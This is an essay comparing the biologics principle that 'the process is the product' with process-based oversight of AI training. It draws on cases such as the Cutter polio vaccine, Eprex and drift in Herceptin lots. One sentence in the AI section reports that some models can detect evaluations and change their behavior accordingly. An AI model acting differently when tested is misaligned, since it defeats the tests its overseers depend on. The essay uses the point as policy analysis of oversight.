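# "The process is the product": biologics regulation and the oversight of AI models that cannot be fully characterized

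## What the doctrine says and the terms it uses

A biologic is a medicine, such as a vaccine, an antibody or a cell therapy, that comes from living material. Manufacturers usually grow biologics in cells or microorganisms, and the product is often too complex for laboratory tests to describe completely. Regulators therefore license and inspect the manufacturing process as well as requiring tests of the product. People in the field sum this up as "the process is the product". The *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Biological Products*, a manual for developers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses the phrase and explains that any change in manufacturing can alter the molecule, so a manufacturer has to define the control points of its process and assure the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that quality will stay consistent.

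Developers of large AI models have a similar problem. They know much more about how they trained a model than about how it will behave, and their tests of the finished model cover only a small fraction of what it can do.

### One antibody and its sugars

A chemist can draw all 21 atoms in an aspirin molecule and confirm with routine tests that a tablet contains it. A second company can make an identical copy, which is why generic drugs exist. Characterization means measuring a product well enough to know the properties that matter for its safety and effect, and chemists can largely do this for aspirin. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Therapeutic Biological Products* contrasts such drugs, which have a well-defined structure, with biologics, which are "usually not fully characterized".

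Trastuzumab, the breast cancer antibody sold as Herceptin, shows how a small structural difference can change a biologic's effect. The molecule is shaped like a Y. Its arms bind HER2, a protein that some breast tumors produce in excess, and its stem can attract immune cells that kill the tumor cell. How strongly the stem does this depends partly on sugar chains that the manufacturing cells attach to it. Beck and Liu (2019), in *Macro- and Micro-Heterogeneity of Natural and Recombinant IgG Antibodies*, describe three main versions of this chain in therapeutic antibodies, with zero, one or two units of the sugar galactose. All three also carry a unit of another sugar, fucose. A minority of chains, outside these main versions, lack fucose. Galactose makes little difference to killing, but antibodies without fucose can kill more strongly, even though a fucose unit makes up only about a thousandth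 of the antibody's mass.

A vial of trastuzumab holds a mixture. According to *Drifts in ADCC-related quality attributes of Herceptin®* (2017), an antibody of this type can exist in more than a hundred forms even when its protein sequence is fixed and the manufacturer controls production well. FDA's *Key Terms & Concepts Related to Biosimilar and Interchangeable Products* refers to "millions of slightly different versions" of the same protein, presumably because the agency counts finer distinctions. Some of the variety comes from the cells, and FDA's *Variation in Biological Products* attributes some to later manufacturing steps and storage. FDA's *Manufacturing and Variation* illustrates this for the public with a mix of jellybean colors that comes out a little different each time.

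### From the lot to the factory

Manufacturers sell trastuzumab in lots. A lot is the quantity of a medicine that one production cycle yields and the company releases together. The US regulations, in eCFR's *§ 210.3 Definitions*, require a lot to have uniform character and quality "within specified limits", which allows some variation within the lot. Each lot has a number that investigators can use to trace its whole manufacturing history.

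A quality attribute is a measurable property of the product that may affect its safety or effectiveness. One example is the share of trastuzumab's sugar chains that lack fucose, which affects how well the drug kills tumor cells. Many other differences between molecules turn out to be harmless, and much of the scientific work in biologics is finding out which ones matter.

The release specification is the list of tests and acceptance limits that a lot must meet before sale. For trastuzumab, one line might set a range for the fucose-free share and another a minimum strength in a cell assay. Manufacturers study the molecule at length during development, then deliberately choose only some of those methods for routine release. FDA's *Q6B Specifications* (1999), guidance that American, European and Japanese regulators developed together, describes specifications as a way to confirm quality rather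 than to fully characterize the product. It covers only proteins that a manufacturer can highly purify and characterize, and excludes cells, whole blood and conventional vaccines, which are even harder to describe by testing.

Process control partly makes up for what tests of the finished product can't show. It means fixing and monitoring the materials, equipment and steps of production so that the output stays within known limits. For an antibody, this includes the cell line, the nutrients, and the temperature and acidity of the culture, since small shifts in such conditions can change the sugars attached to the antibody. Manufacturers also test the material during production, for instance for viruses at the end of cell culture. FDA sometimes lets a manufacturer skip a test on the finished product if studies show that the process reliably removes the impurity the test would detect.

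Good manufacturing practice is the body of legally binding rules on how companies make, document and inspect medicines. It applies to aspirin as much as to antibodies, and for aspirin the reason is partly statistical. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because testing destroys the tablets. If all 100 pass, the defect rate could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, or some 60,000 bad tablets. The agency concludes that testing alone is not adequate. Consistent with this, the law treats a drug from a factory that breaks the rules as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

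Other drugs are also subject to factory rules, but a biologic's manufacturing process helps determine which medicine it is. Regulators use two further terms when the process changes. Comparability means showing that a product made after a manufacturing change is similar enough to the earlier one for the old safety evidence to still apply. FDA may accept laboratory tests alone or ask for new clinical studies. A biosimilar is a biologic from another manufacturer, which regulators approve because it is highly similar to one they have already licensed. The second manufacturer has its own cell line and process, so biosimilars could hardly exist if regulators took "the process is the product" literally. Regulators gradually stopped doing so as laboratory methods improved.

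### Two claims under one slogan

FDA's statement of the doctrine is more qualified than the slogan. The agency writes that complex biologics are "often defined by their manufacturing processes" because the ability to identify their active components is limited. It adds that a manufacturing change can in some cases alter the molecule in ways that standard chemical and molecular-biology techniques might miss, and that the alteration could still "profoundly alter the safety or efficacy profile".

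The doctrine combines two claims, and the first is that tests are incomplete. In the example of the 100 tablets, tests are incomplete because the company examines only a few units. Biologics pose a harder problem, because tests can miss something about the very sample being tested. FDA acknowledges that physical and chemical methods may be unable to confirm how a complex protein folds, so manufacturers infer the fold from whether the protein works. FDA also notes, in slides on biologics, that a given method may not fully resolve a critical quality attribute. *Biosimilars 101* (Camacho, Frost and colleagues, 2014) says that current techniques can characterize many but not all of the differences between two manufacturers' versions of a biologic. Amgen, which sells biologics, employed some of the paper's authors, but on this point they agree with the regulators.

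The other claim is that a controlled process makes untested lots resemble those patients received in clinical trials. Steven Kozlowski, then head of FDA's Office of Biotechnology Products, describes the reasoning in BioPharm International's *Protein Therapeutics and the Regulation of Quality* (2007). In the late 1980s, testing the end product gave little information about how a complex biologic would perform in patients, so the strategy was to keep the commercial process the same as the one that had produced the clinical lots. The trial results then applied to later lots because the same process had made them. Kozlowski calls "the process is the product" a mantra of that period.

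Suppose that patients in a trial do well on a mixture of a hundred antibody variants. Under this second claim, nobody has to know what each variant does, provided that the next lot contains the same mixture. FDA similarly says that a manufacturer that demonstrates a consistent pattern of variants may not need to evaluate the safety and activity of each one.

The doctrine needs both claims, and neither implies the other. If tests are incomplete and the process is erratic, regulators can't rely on process records to predict the next lot, and the only safe course would be to try every lot in patients. If the tests are complete and the process is consistent, process control may still save money, but regulators could judge the medicine by testing it. The doctrine also depends on the initial clinical trial, because a consistent process can repeatedly make a harmful product.

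Trastuzumab provides some evidence on each claim. *Drifts in ADCC-related quality attributes of Herceptin®* reports tests on up to 103 lots, which a team developing a biosimilar bought from European and American distributors. The lots had expiry dates from March 2015 to December 2019. Among those expiring up to July 2018, every property the team measured was highly consistent, as the second claim predicts. In lots expiring from August 2018, the share of fucose-free sugar chains fell below the range of all the earlier lots, and the antibody's ability to direct immune cells against tumor cells (the "ADCC" of the title) fell with it. A different sugar pattern then raised that ability again in American lots expiring from June 2019. Binding to HER2, the direct effect on tumor growth, and the measures of size and intactness held steady throughout, so a release specification limited to those tests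 would have passed every lot.

*The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of drug trials, reports that the drift was discovered through biosimilar development, that routine surveillance had missed it, and that its effect on patients is still not fully known. *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment*, a 2024 review, counts only two reports of such unwanted drifts among cancer antibodies. This low count gives some support to process control, but less than it seems to, because not every product has competitors with a reason to buy and measure a hundred lots.

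### How developers make an AI model

A language model is a program that continues text, and its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. A training run is one execution of the process that produces the weights. Developers begin with a data recipe, which is the choice, filtering and mixing of the training data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, mixed nine sources, including a large web collection (40.2 percent), Reddit (11.9 percent), books (8.1 percent) and Wikipedia (6.0 percent). The training program then feeds this text to the model in batches. At each step the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The main run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) took 100,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each on 64 processors, a small run by commercial standards.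 It used only about 9 percent of the text the researchers had collected.

A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a new seed changed the starting weights and the order of the training data. A rerun is a second run meant to repeat the first. Reruns are expensive, and the researchers ran most configurations only once because they could not afford more.

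The first long stage leaves a model that continues text without much regard for what a user wants. Post-training shapes its behavior, including what it refuses to do. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with a published recipe that was post-trained in three steps. It imitated good answers in supervised fine-tuning, learned from pairs of better and worse answers in preference tuning, and was rewarded for successful attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The final weights are a file that can be copied exactly, so testing one copy tests them all, and the problem of the 2 million tablets does not arise. Anyone who holds the file can also read every number in it, whereas no one can describe a vial of antibody that completely, but nobody can yet tell from the numbers what the model will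 do in general. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers an earlier Olmo model, describes released weights as only the "final" artifacts of complex recipes and pipelines, and as insufficient for many kinds of research into model behavior.

The remaining option is to test the model on prompts, but no test set comes near to covering them all. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens, and real prompts run to thousands. If a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. Even that bound assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send, and someone trying to misuse a model will look for prompts that do not. Unlike an antibody in an assay, a model may also behave differently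 because it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behavior accordingly.

The claim that tests are incomplete therefore seems to hold for AI models at least as well as for antibodies. The case for process-based oversight, meaning regulation or audit of how developers make a model as distinct from tests of the finished model, also needs a counterpart to the second claim. The counterpart would be that if a developer controls the data recipe and the training steps, the resulting models will be alike in the behavior that nobody tested. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is true. If it is, even if only in some respects, there is still the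 question of whether the reasoning that led regulators to inspect the factories of biologics manufacturers also justifies overseeing how developers train AI models.

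## How biologics law came to license the process, and where it now trusts tests

Congress began licensing the makers of biologics some eighty years before the slogan took hold, initially for a different reason. In 1901 the St. Louis health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin from the blood serum of immunized horses. One of the horses, Jim, developed tetanus, and the staff killed him on October 2. Doctors still injected serum drawn from him on September 30, when he was already incubating the disease, and 13 children died.

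Some of that serum was in bottles labeled August 24. The serum actually drawn in August was clean, and a simple animal test would have shown that the September serum was not. So the antitoxin wasn't too complex to test, but the laboratory had lost track of which serum was in which bottle and had released untested serum. That same autumn, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations.

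In the summer of 1902, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required a federal license for any establishment making vaccines, serums or antitoxins for sale across state lines. Inspectors could enter at any reasonable hour, and the government could suspend or revoke the license. Each package had to carry the maker's name, address and license number and an expiry date. The Hygienic Laboratory, the forerunner of NIH, ran the program and also bought products on the open market to test them. Inspection was a sensible response to what happened in St. Louis, because a test on one bottle cannot establish that the next bottle holds the same serum. Factory rules for aspirin rest on similar reasoning, which would hold even if tests could describe a biologic completely.

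In 1944 Congress folded the Act into the Public Health Service Act, which required both the establishment and the product to meet standards for continued safety, purity and potency. Companies applied separately for a product license, describing the manufacturing method, tests and clinical results, and for an establishment license, describing the buildings, equipment, air and water systems, and staff. FDA took over the program from NIH in 1972.

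The idea that tests could not describe the product became central with the first genetically engineered proteins in the 1980s. Matching the commercial process to the one that made the clinical lots, the strategy Steven Kozlowski described, was expensive for companies. A firm that ran its main trial on material from a small pilot plant and then moved to a larger one might have to repeat the trial, so firms had reason to build the commercial plant before they knew whether the drug worked. They also had reason not to use better purification methods they found after approval.

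### Comparability in place of sameness

FDA began loosening these requirements with the products it could describe best. In December 1995 it stopped requiring makers of "well-characterized" monoclonal antibodies and engineered proteins to submit samples and test records from each lot and wait for official release. In May 1996 it dropped the establishment license for roughly the same group, which it now called "specified" biotechnology products. Vaccines and blood products stayed under the old requirements. In the FDA Modernization Act of November 1997, Congress merged the two licenses into a single biologics license for every biologic, including vaccines. The merger had a limited effect because the single application still describes the factory and FDA still inspects it.

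FDA's April 1996 guidance on comparability mattered more. In it the agency explained that better production and test methods had made it less necessary to define biologics by their process. A manufacturer could now change its process without automatically repeating its clinical trials. It would compare old and new lots side by side, first with chemical and physical tests and assays of biological activity. If these left doubt, it would go on to animal studies, studies of how the drug moves through the human body, and finally trials of safety or efficacy.

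The multiple sclerosis drug Avonex, a form of the protein interferon beta, shows what this meant in practice. Its main trial used material from a German joint venture of Biogen. The venture later folded, and Biogen had to develop its own cell line. Comparison showed that the first new line's product did not match the trial material, so Biogen tried another, whose product did. FDA approved that product in May 1996 without a second efficacy trial. Berlex, which sold a competing interferon, sued the agency and lost. The failed first attempt shows that a new cell line can yield a different product even when the maker is trying to copy the old one. It also shows that the tests of the mid-1990s could catch at least some such differences, though not how many they missed.

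In November 2004, the international group behind the Q6B guideline on specifications adopted a common version of this approach, called Q5E. Under Q5E, a product is comparable after a manufacturing change if its quality attributes are "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, to what they were before and the change has had no adverse effect on safety or efficacy. The manufacturer must already know enough to predict that any remaining differences are harmless.

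When a manufacturer changes its process, it first identifies which steps the change affects and which quality attributes it could shift. It then compares lots made before and after the change. The release specification is generally not enough for this comparison, so the manufacturer reuses some of the broader characterization methods from development. It also examines measurements taken during production, from the altered step onward, and may store old and new material under harsh conditions to see whether both degrade in the same way.

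Q5E is stricter than the phrase "highly similar" suggests. If the lots match and the methods could have detected a relevant difference, the manufacturer can stop testing. If the lots match but the methods were too weak to detect one, the manufacturer has to do more testing. If the lots differ, the manufacturer has to consider animal or human studies unless existing knowledge shows that the difference is harmless. If the difference is large enough, the lots are different products.

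The guideline's scope is narrow for the same reason. Like Q6B, Q5E covers proteins that a manufacturer can highly purify and characterize, and products made from them. A manufacturer of living cells can apply its logic, but regulators wrote it without assuming that tests for cells would be good enough.

### Changes agreed in advance, and lots that test the process

After approval, how much notice a company must give FDA depends on how much harm a manufacturing change could do. The company needs FDA's approval for a major change before it sells any of the new material. It must notify the agency of a moderate change, usually 30 days ahead, and can leave a minor one for its annual report. Since 1997 the regulations have also allowed a comparability protocol, in which the company and the agency agree on the terms of a change before it takes place.

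Suppose a company that makes an antibody expects to move from smaller culture tanks to larger ones in two years. It writes down the change, the tests it will run on the new lots and the limits that each result must fall within. For an antibody like trastuzumab the list would include the share of sugar chains without fucose. FDA reviews the protocol as if it were a major change. When the company later installs the tanks and every result falls within the limits, it can report the change in a lower category and sell the new lots sooner. If a result falls outside, the company loses the faster route and has to explain the difference. (FDA has since adopted a similar device for medical software that uses AI.)

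A comparability protocol shifts reliance from the process to the tests, but only for changes whose effects the company can foresee. The company has to know in advance which product attributes a change might affect and how large an effect would matter. When FDA first drafted guidance on these protocols in 2003, it advised against using them where the agreed tests could not determine whether the change had harmed the product.

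Process validation is the collection of evidence that a process consistently yields a product of the required quality. Neither comparability nor a protocol establishes this for a new process. Before approval, the company runs the full commercial process several times and takes many more samples than it would in routine production. The resulting batches are called conformance lots or, in FDA's newer term, process performance qualification (PPQ) batches. Companies customarily made three in a row, but according to FDA's *Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Flexibilities for Developing Human Cellular and Gene Therapy* (2026), neither the agency's licensing requirements nor its rules on good manufacturing practice set a minimum.

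Three lots are very weak evidence if treated as a random sample. Even if all three pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a process that fails 63 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing three times running. Three passing lots are convincing only together with other knowledge, such as how the culture responds to temperature and which purification step removes which impurity. FDA's 2011 guidance on process validation reflects this by making the conformance lots the second of three stages, after process design and before monitoring that continues for as long as the company makes the product.

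### Biosimilars without efficacy trials

A biosimilar is a harder test of FDA's confidence in characterization. Under comparability, a manufacturer compares its own product before and after a change, with years of production records to help interpret the result. A biosimilar maker works from vials of the original product bought from pharmacies and distributors. It does not know the original company's process, so it cannot argue that its own process is similar.

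In 2010 Congress nonetheless opened an abbreviated route for such products. According to *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, an applicant must show no "clinically meaningful differences" from the original. For most of the years since, companies have expected to run a comparative efficacy study, a trial in which some patients receive the biosimilar and others the original.

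On October 29, 2025, FDA issued draft guidance that would drop this study for many therapeutic proteins. The agency proposes that a company consider leaving it out when three conditions hold:

- Both products come from clonal cell lines, meaning that all the cells in a line descend from one cell, and it is possible to purify the products highly and characterize them well.
- Scientists generally understand how the original's quality attributes relate to its effect in patients, and the laboratory comparison can measure those attributes.
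- A study that compares how the two drugs move through the human body, known as a pharmacokinetic study, is feasible and clinically relevant.

The last condition excludes some products that meet the other two. RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study*, a report from the professional society for regulatory staff, gives the agency's example of a drug that acts locally, for which blood levels may mean little. FDA may still want an efficacy trial for such a drug, for instance one injected into the eye.

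FDA's reason is that laboratory comparison usually detects differences between two proteins better than a trial does. This is plausible because trial results are imprecise. In a trial with 250 patients in each group, where about 60 percent respond to the original drug, the measured difference between the groups has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points in either direction. If the trial accepts any result whose whole margin of error stays within 15 points of no difference, a biosimilar that helps 5 fewer patients in every hundred will pass more often than it fails. Laboratory methods can detect much smaller changes, as they did with the drift in Herceptin's sugars.

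The trials are also expensive. Fierce Pharma's *FDA unveils 4th revision of draft guidance for looser biosimilar testing requirements* cites FDA's figures of one to three years and $24 million per study, and adds that biologics make up 5 percent of US prescriptions but 51 percent of drug spending. Cost is clearly a motive, but the proposal is not only an American attempt to cut prices. Alston & Bird's *Comparative Efficacy Studies Are No Longer the Default Requirement for Biosimilars* (2025) describes it as consistent with what European regulators require and says it formalizes advice FDA was already giving in some cases.

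The industry divided along commercial lines. *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that groups representing biosimilar companies supported the draft and asked FDA to state that laboratory comparison is the "new default". The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represents the originator companies, disagreed about the trials. The dispute goes back to at least 2003, when the biotechnology industry's trade group petitioned FDA not to approve copies of therapeutic proteins without a full set of clinical data. Its members were already using comparability to avoid repeating trials of their own products.

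Originators stand to gain when their competitors have to run expensive trials, but they have a reasonable argument for requiring them. Laboratory comparisons detect differences only in the attributes someone thought to measure. A trial is less sensitive, but its results reflect the whole molecule, including properties nobody has identified. An originator that changes its own process also has a record of how earlier variations turned out, which a biosimilar company lacks.

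I think the draft's conditions answer most of this for a familiar antibody.

Products with a poorly understood mechanism fail the condition about quality attributes, and some human evidence remains in every case. RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study* reports FDA commissioner Marty Makary as saying that laboratory comparison, pharmacokinetic data and an assessment of immunogenicity (whether patients' immune systems react to the drug) may sometimes be enough. The biosimilar also still relies on the original drug's efficacy trials, which show that a protein like it works, while laboratory tests show that the two proteins are alike.

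FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft by early December 2026, but it has kept moving in the same direction. It withdrew its 2015 guidance on the subject, explaining that its scientific understanding had evolved, and proposed changes that could cut the cost of pharmacokinetic studies by up to half. Sarah Yim, who directs FDA's biosimilars office, has also been urging companies to rely less on efficacy trials, according to RAPS's *FDA official urges sponsors to use alternatives to clinical efficacy studies*.

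### Cell and gene therapies

None of this extends to cell and gene therapies. In one common kind, a company takes immune cells from a cancer patient, inserts a gene that directs them against the tumor, grows them for several days and returns them to the patient. Each patient's cells form a separate lot. The product is alive, its starting material differs from person to person, and there may be only days to test it.

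Potency, a product's specific ability to produce its intended effect, is the hardest property to pin down. In its draft *Potency Assurance for Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* (2023), FDA explains that the law requires a potency test on every lot, using a sample taken after all the steps that might affect potency. If freezing could damage the cells, for example, the company should test them after freezing. But a product with a very short shelf life may reach the patient before a test on living cells can finish. FDA suggests releasing such a lot based on faster physical or chemical tests, starting the slower test at once and reading its result afterwards. That result comes too late to protect the patient who received the lot, but it can show that the process has begun to fail.

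FDA therefore asks companies to assure potency in several layers. They design the process to yield potent lots, check the materials, monitor production conditions, and test both samples along the way and the finished lot. A growth factor used to feed the cells may need its own activity test before use, and the time in culture may need a limit because cells die or change when they grow for too long. When one layer is weak, the others have to make up for it. If a company doesn't understand the attributes behind potency well, or has no time to measure them, FDA writes that process design and process control should be "more stringent and extensive". This is a graded form of the old doctrine, with more process control needed when the tests are weaker.

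The draft also departs from the idea of a fixed process. Because patients' cells vary so much, FDA recommends adapting the steps to the material where feasible. For instance, a company might grow a slow-dividing batch for longer. Following identical steps every time could make the final lots less alike. The company has to hold the outcome constant, so it needs to know how the steps affect the cells.

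According to AgencyIQ's *Draft guidance on potency assays for CGT products garners extensive stakeholder input*, FDA's draft gave potency tests a smaller role than its 2011 guidance had and put more weight on quality control as a whole. Matthew Klinker, who heads one of FDA's cell therapy branches, defended the shift by saying, "Testing a product for sterility is not what makes it sterile."

On November 2, 2026, FDA (2026) announced the final version, which replaces the 2011 guidance. The announcement lists much the same layers as the draft, including controls for variable raw materials, testing during manufacture and laboratory tests of each batch's biological activity. FDA again asks companies to attend to potency from early development until after approval. The 2023 draft describes a well-designed manufacturing process as the foundation of the strategy, while the announcement first mentions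 testing and verifying every batch before it reaches a patient. The emphasis differs slightly, but a press release is weak evidence of a change in policy, and the layered structure appears to remain.

FDA's other 2026 guidance, however, relaxes some demands on the process for these same products. In January, the agency made clear that it does not require three process-validation lots for cell and gene therapies, according to Covington's *FDA Announces a Flexible Approach on Chemistry Manufacturing and Control* (2026). In May, it issued guidance on manufacturing flexibilities, which *FDA's Guidance On Cell And Gene CMC Codifies Flexibility* (Habtemariam, Trinh and O'Connell, 2026) describes as formalizing the approach previewed in January.

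Under the May guidance, a company proposes how many conformance lots to make and justifies the number by how well it understands the product and the process, how complex the process is and how tightly it controls the steps. FDA may let the company sell a conformance lot before the whole validation study is complete, provided that the lot meets its release specification. When only a few lots exist, FDA may also accept a provisional specification, with the understanding that the company will revisit the limits once it has made more. Without these allowances, there could be no product for a disease with forty patients a year.

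Even with these concessions, FDA expects validation data in the license application, and any later change to the specification needs its prior approval. It is also stricter about manufacturing changes than it is for antibodies. The agency considers changes riskier for these therapies than for conventional biologics because of the limited knowledge, small quantities and complicated processes typical of them, and it recommends a risk assessment for every change. During clinical development it may accept limited comparability data, but only for a minor change with a low risk to quality.

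### The same process or a controlled one

FDA has come to rely less on the process where characterization has improved, and still relies on it where it has not. It has drawn nearly the same boundary each time, around "well-characterized" proteins in 1995, proteins that a manufacturer can purify and characterize under Q5E, and purified proteins from clonal cell lines in the October 2025 draft. Politics and prices affected the timing. The reforms of the mid-1990s came during a White House campaign to reduce regulation, and the biosimilar proposals are openly about cost. But cost alone doesn't explain the boundary, because cell and gene therapies are among the most expensive medicines and FDA has not offered their makers the same shortcut.

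The May 2026 guidance is the main exception. FDA accepted fewer validation lots, and so more uncertainty, because the patients were few and seriously ill, not because tests of living cells had become good enough to replace the lots. How much evidence regulators demand thus depends on what patients would lose by waiting, as well as on how well anyone can measure the product.

The slogan combines two requirements. The first is that a company keep using the same process. Better tests have steadily weakened this requirement, first for a manufacturer's own changes and then for competitors. The second is that a company control whatever process it uses, with records, validation and inspection. FDA has kept this requirement for every biologic, including those it can characterize well, so a biosimilar company that skips its efficacy trial still has to validate its own process and open its factory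 to inspectors. A rule for AI developers could likewise require them to repeat a training recipe or only to control and document the one they use, and the two rules would need different evidence.

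## Case reports of manufacturing changes that altered a biologic

The amount of evidence a company should have to produce when it changes its process depends partly on how often such changes affect patients. The best-known cases involve a polio vaccine, an anemia drug, an enzyme for a rare muscle disease and trastuzumab. They support the doctrine that the process is the product to different degrees, and no process change is publicly known for trastuzumab.

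### Live virus in the Cutter polio vaccine

Jonas Salk made his polio vaccine by growing the virus in monkey cells and killing it with formaldehyde. Killed virus can still provoke immunity, but the manufacturer has to be sure that it is all dead. Quillette's *It works! It works! It works!* (2021) explains how Salk calculated how long to treat the virus. One dose held about a million live particles before treatment, and formaldehyde cut the number tenfold every 12 hours, leaving about one after three days. The measurements fell on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Salk extended the line and concluded that six days would leave one live particle in a million doses, and nine days one in a trillion.

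Nobody could check the extended part of the line by testing the vaccine. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus and testers examine 500 doses, they will miss the virus about 60 percent of the time, even with a perfect test. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that in April 1954 the committee advising on the field trial judged the remaining risk to be at a level "below which it cannot be measured by practicable laboratory procedure". According to the same report, the original idea was that the process itself provided a wide margin of safety.

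The trial's organizers relied on testing as well as the process. Before any vaccine went into the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government's laboratory each tested it. Two of the first six lots failed in the government's laboratory and two more failed the manufacturer's tests, so the organizers postponed the start by four weeks. City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce* adds that the organizers required manufacturers to report any difficulty in eliminating live virus and to produce 11 successive lots free of it. About 420,000 children received the vaccine, and it paralyzed none of them.

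On April 12, 1955, the day the trial's results came out, the government licensed six companies. Its instructions left out both of those requirements. Salk's protocol for the trial was 55 pages long, while the recipe for commercial production was five pages and left companies plenty of room to differ (Prabhu 2021, *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a review of a history of the affair). One of the six companies, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, had made lots for the trial that passed the tests. But to reduce variability, the organizers used vaccine only from the two largest producers, so the trial had shown only that those two companies' vaccine was safe.

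The government released most lots after reading the manufacturer's records. Its laboratory completed tissue-culture tests, which look for live virus growing in cells, on about half the lots, and monkey tests on only six. The records covered only the lots that a company proposed to sell, so a company could discard lot after lot in which the virus had survived without the government seeing any record of them.

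On April 25 the Public Health Service learned of a Chicago child who had become paralyzed about a week after a Cutter injection. Five more cases in California followed the next day, and on April 27 Cutter recalled its vaccine. By then about 400,000 people had received it. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall) reports 204 associated cases, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Vaccinated children passed on the virus, so only 79 of the cases were in vaccinated people, while 105 were in their families and 20 in the wider community. *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) gives 70,000 mild infections, 200 people permanently paralyzed and 10 dead.

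Investigators had good evidence that Cutter's vaccine was responsible. Among first and second graders who received it in school clinics, 35 developed polio, compared with 5 expected from past rates. For the two companies that had supplied the trial, the counts were close to those expected, with 29 cases against 24 for Eli Lilly and 2 against 3 for Parke-Davis. In 43 of 55 paralytic Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, much as it did in monkeys that researchers had injected with live virus.

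The harm also varied widely between Cutter's own batches, though the same factory made them all from the same recipe. Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*, traced 168 cases to particular batches. Two batches, which supplied about 124,000 of some 405,000 injections, accounted for 138 of these cases. Another batch supplied 34,000 injections and caused no known case.

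After four months, Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported the government's conclusions about what had gone wrong in the factory. Six of 17 lots had caused an abnormal number of cases, and the formaldehyde had not killed all the virus, but nobody could find the exact reason. Investigators had by then recovered live virus from three of the six lots, and Time later reported that they had found it in all six. Salk came to think that inadequate filtration had left cell debris in the vaccine, which shielded some virus from the formaldehyde. Prabhu reports Offit's finding that more than one company had changed its filtration method. Virus shielded by debris dies more slowly than free virus, so the line on Salk's graph would flatten out at levels too low for testers to measure.

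This strongly supports the idea that a seemingly minor step can change the product in a way that release tests miss. It gives weaker support for relying on the process, because all the companies had trouble killing the virus on schedule, and the government's report acknowledged that live virus turned up fairly often after the process should have been complete. As Prabhu notes, sensitive enough tests would have kept the bad vaccine off the market. But the tests of 1955 could be poor even when scientists knew which lot to suspect. One lot from another company, Wyeth, came under strong suspicion after cases in Maryland, but according to Langmuir and colleagues, government and outside laboratories tested it extensively and never found live virus.

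The government responded by strengthening both kinds of control. It required larger samples and more tests at two critical points in production, and sent scientists into the factories. It also planned to rely mainly on "tests in process", as jet engine makers did, with a final test to supplement them.

### Eprex and the missing albumin

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to make red blood cells. Patients with kidney failure produce too little erythropoietin. Johnson & Johnson sold the drug outside the United States as Eprex, which contained albumin, a human blood protein that kept the hormone stable. In 1998, the company replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent, and the amino acid glycine because European regulators worried that human blood products might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The hormone and the cells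 that made it stayed the same.

Over the next few years, some patients who had been doing well on the drug became severely anemic. They had pure red cell aplasia, a condition in which the marrow almost stops making red cells. Their immune systems had produced antibodies against the drug, which so closely resembles the natural hormone that the antibodies neutralized both. Stopping the injections was therefore not enough, and patients depended on transfusions. *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Antierythropoietin Antibodies in Patients Treated with Recombinant Erythropoietin* (Casadevall et al., 2002) describes 13 such patients, almost all of whom had taken Eprex.

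*Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy* (Bennett et al., 2004) reports 175 cases with Eprex up to April 2004, 11 with NeoRecormon, a competing product, and 5 with Epogen, the American version of epoetin alfa. For 2001 to 2003, it estimates 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex without albumin, 6 for Eprex with albumin, 1 for NeoRecormon and 0.2 for Epogen. The estimated rate for the new Eprex formulation was three times that for the old one, but the loss of albumin cannot explain why even the old formulation had a much higher rate than the other two products.

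Johnson & Johnson's researchers argued that polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and that these chemicals provoked the immune system. Other scientists suspected that polysorbate 80 formed tiny clusters carrying several hormone molecules each, which the immune system might attack as if they were viruses, or that the new formulation was less stable when not kept cold. Nearly all the cases followed injection under the skin, which is more likely than injection into a vein to provoke antibodies.

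In December 2002, European authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with chronic kidney disease. The company also switched to coated stoppers and tightened its storage instructions. Bennett and colleagues found that the rate of pure red cell aplasia fell by 83 percent worldwide after measures on storage, handling and injection. Because several things had changed at nearly the same time, the drop did not establish the cause. Years later, researchers investigated a different epoetin, whose trial had stopped after two patients developed antibodies, and pointed to traces of tungsten left from making the syringes.

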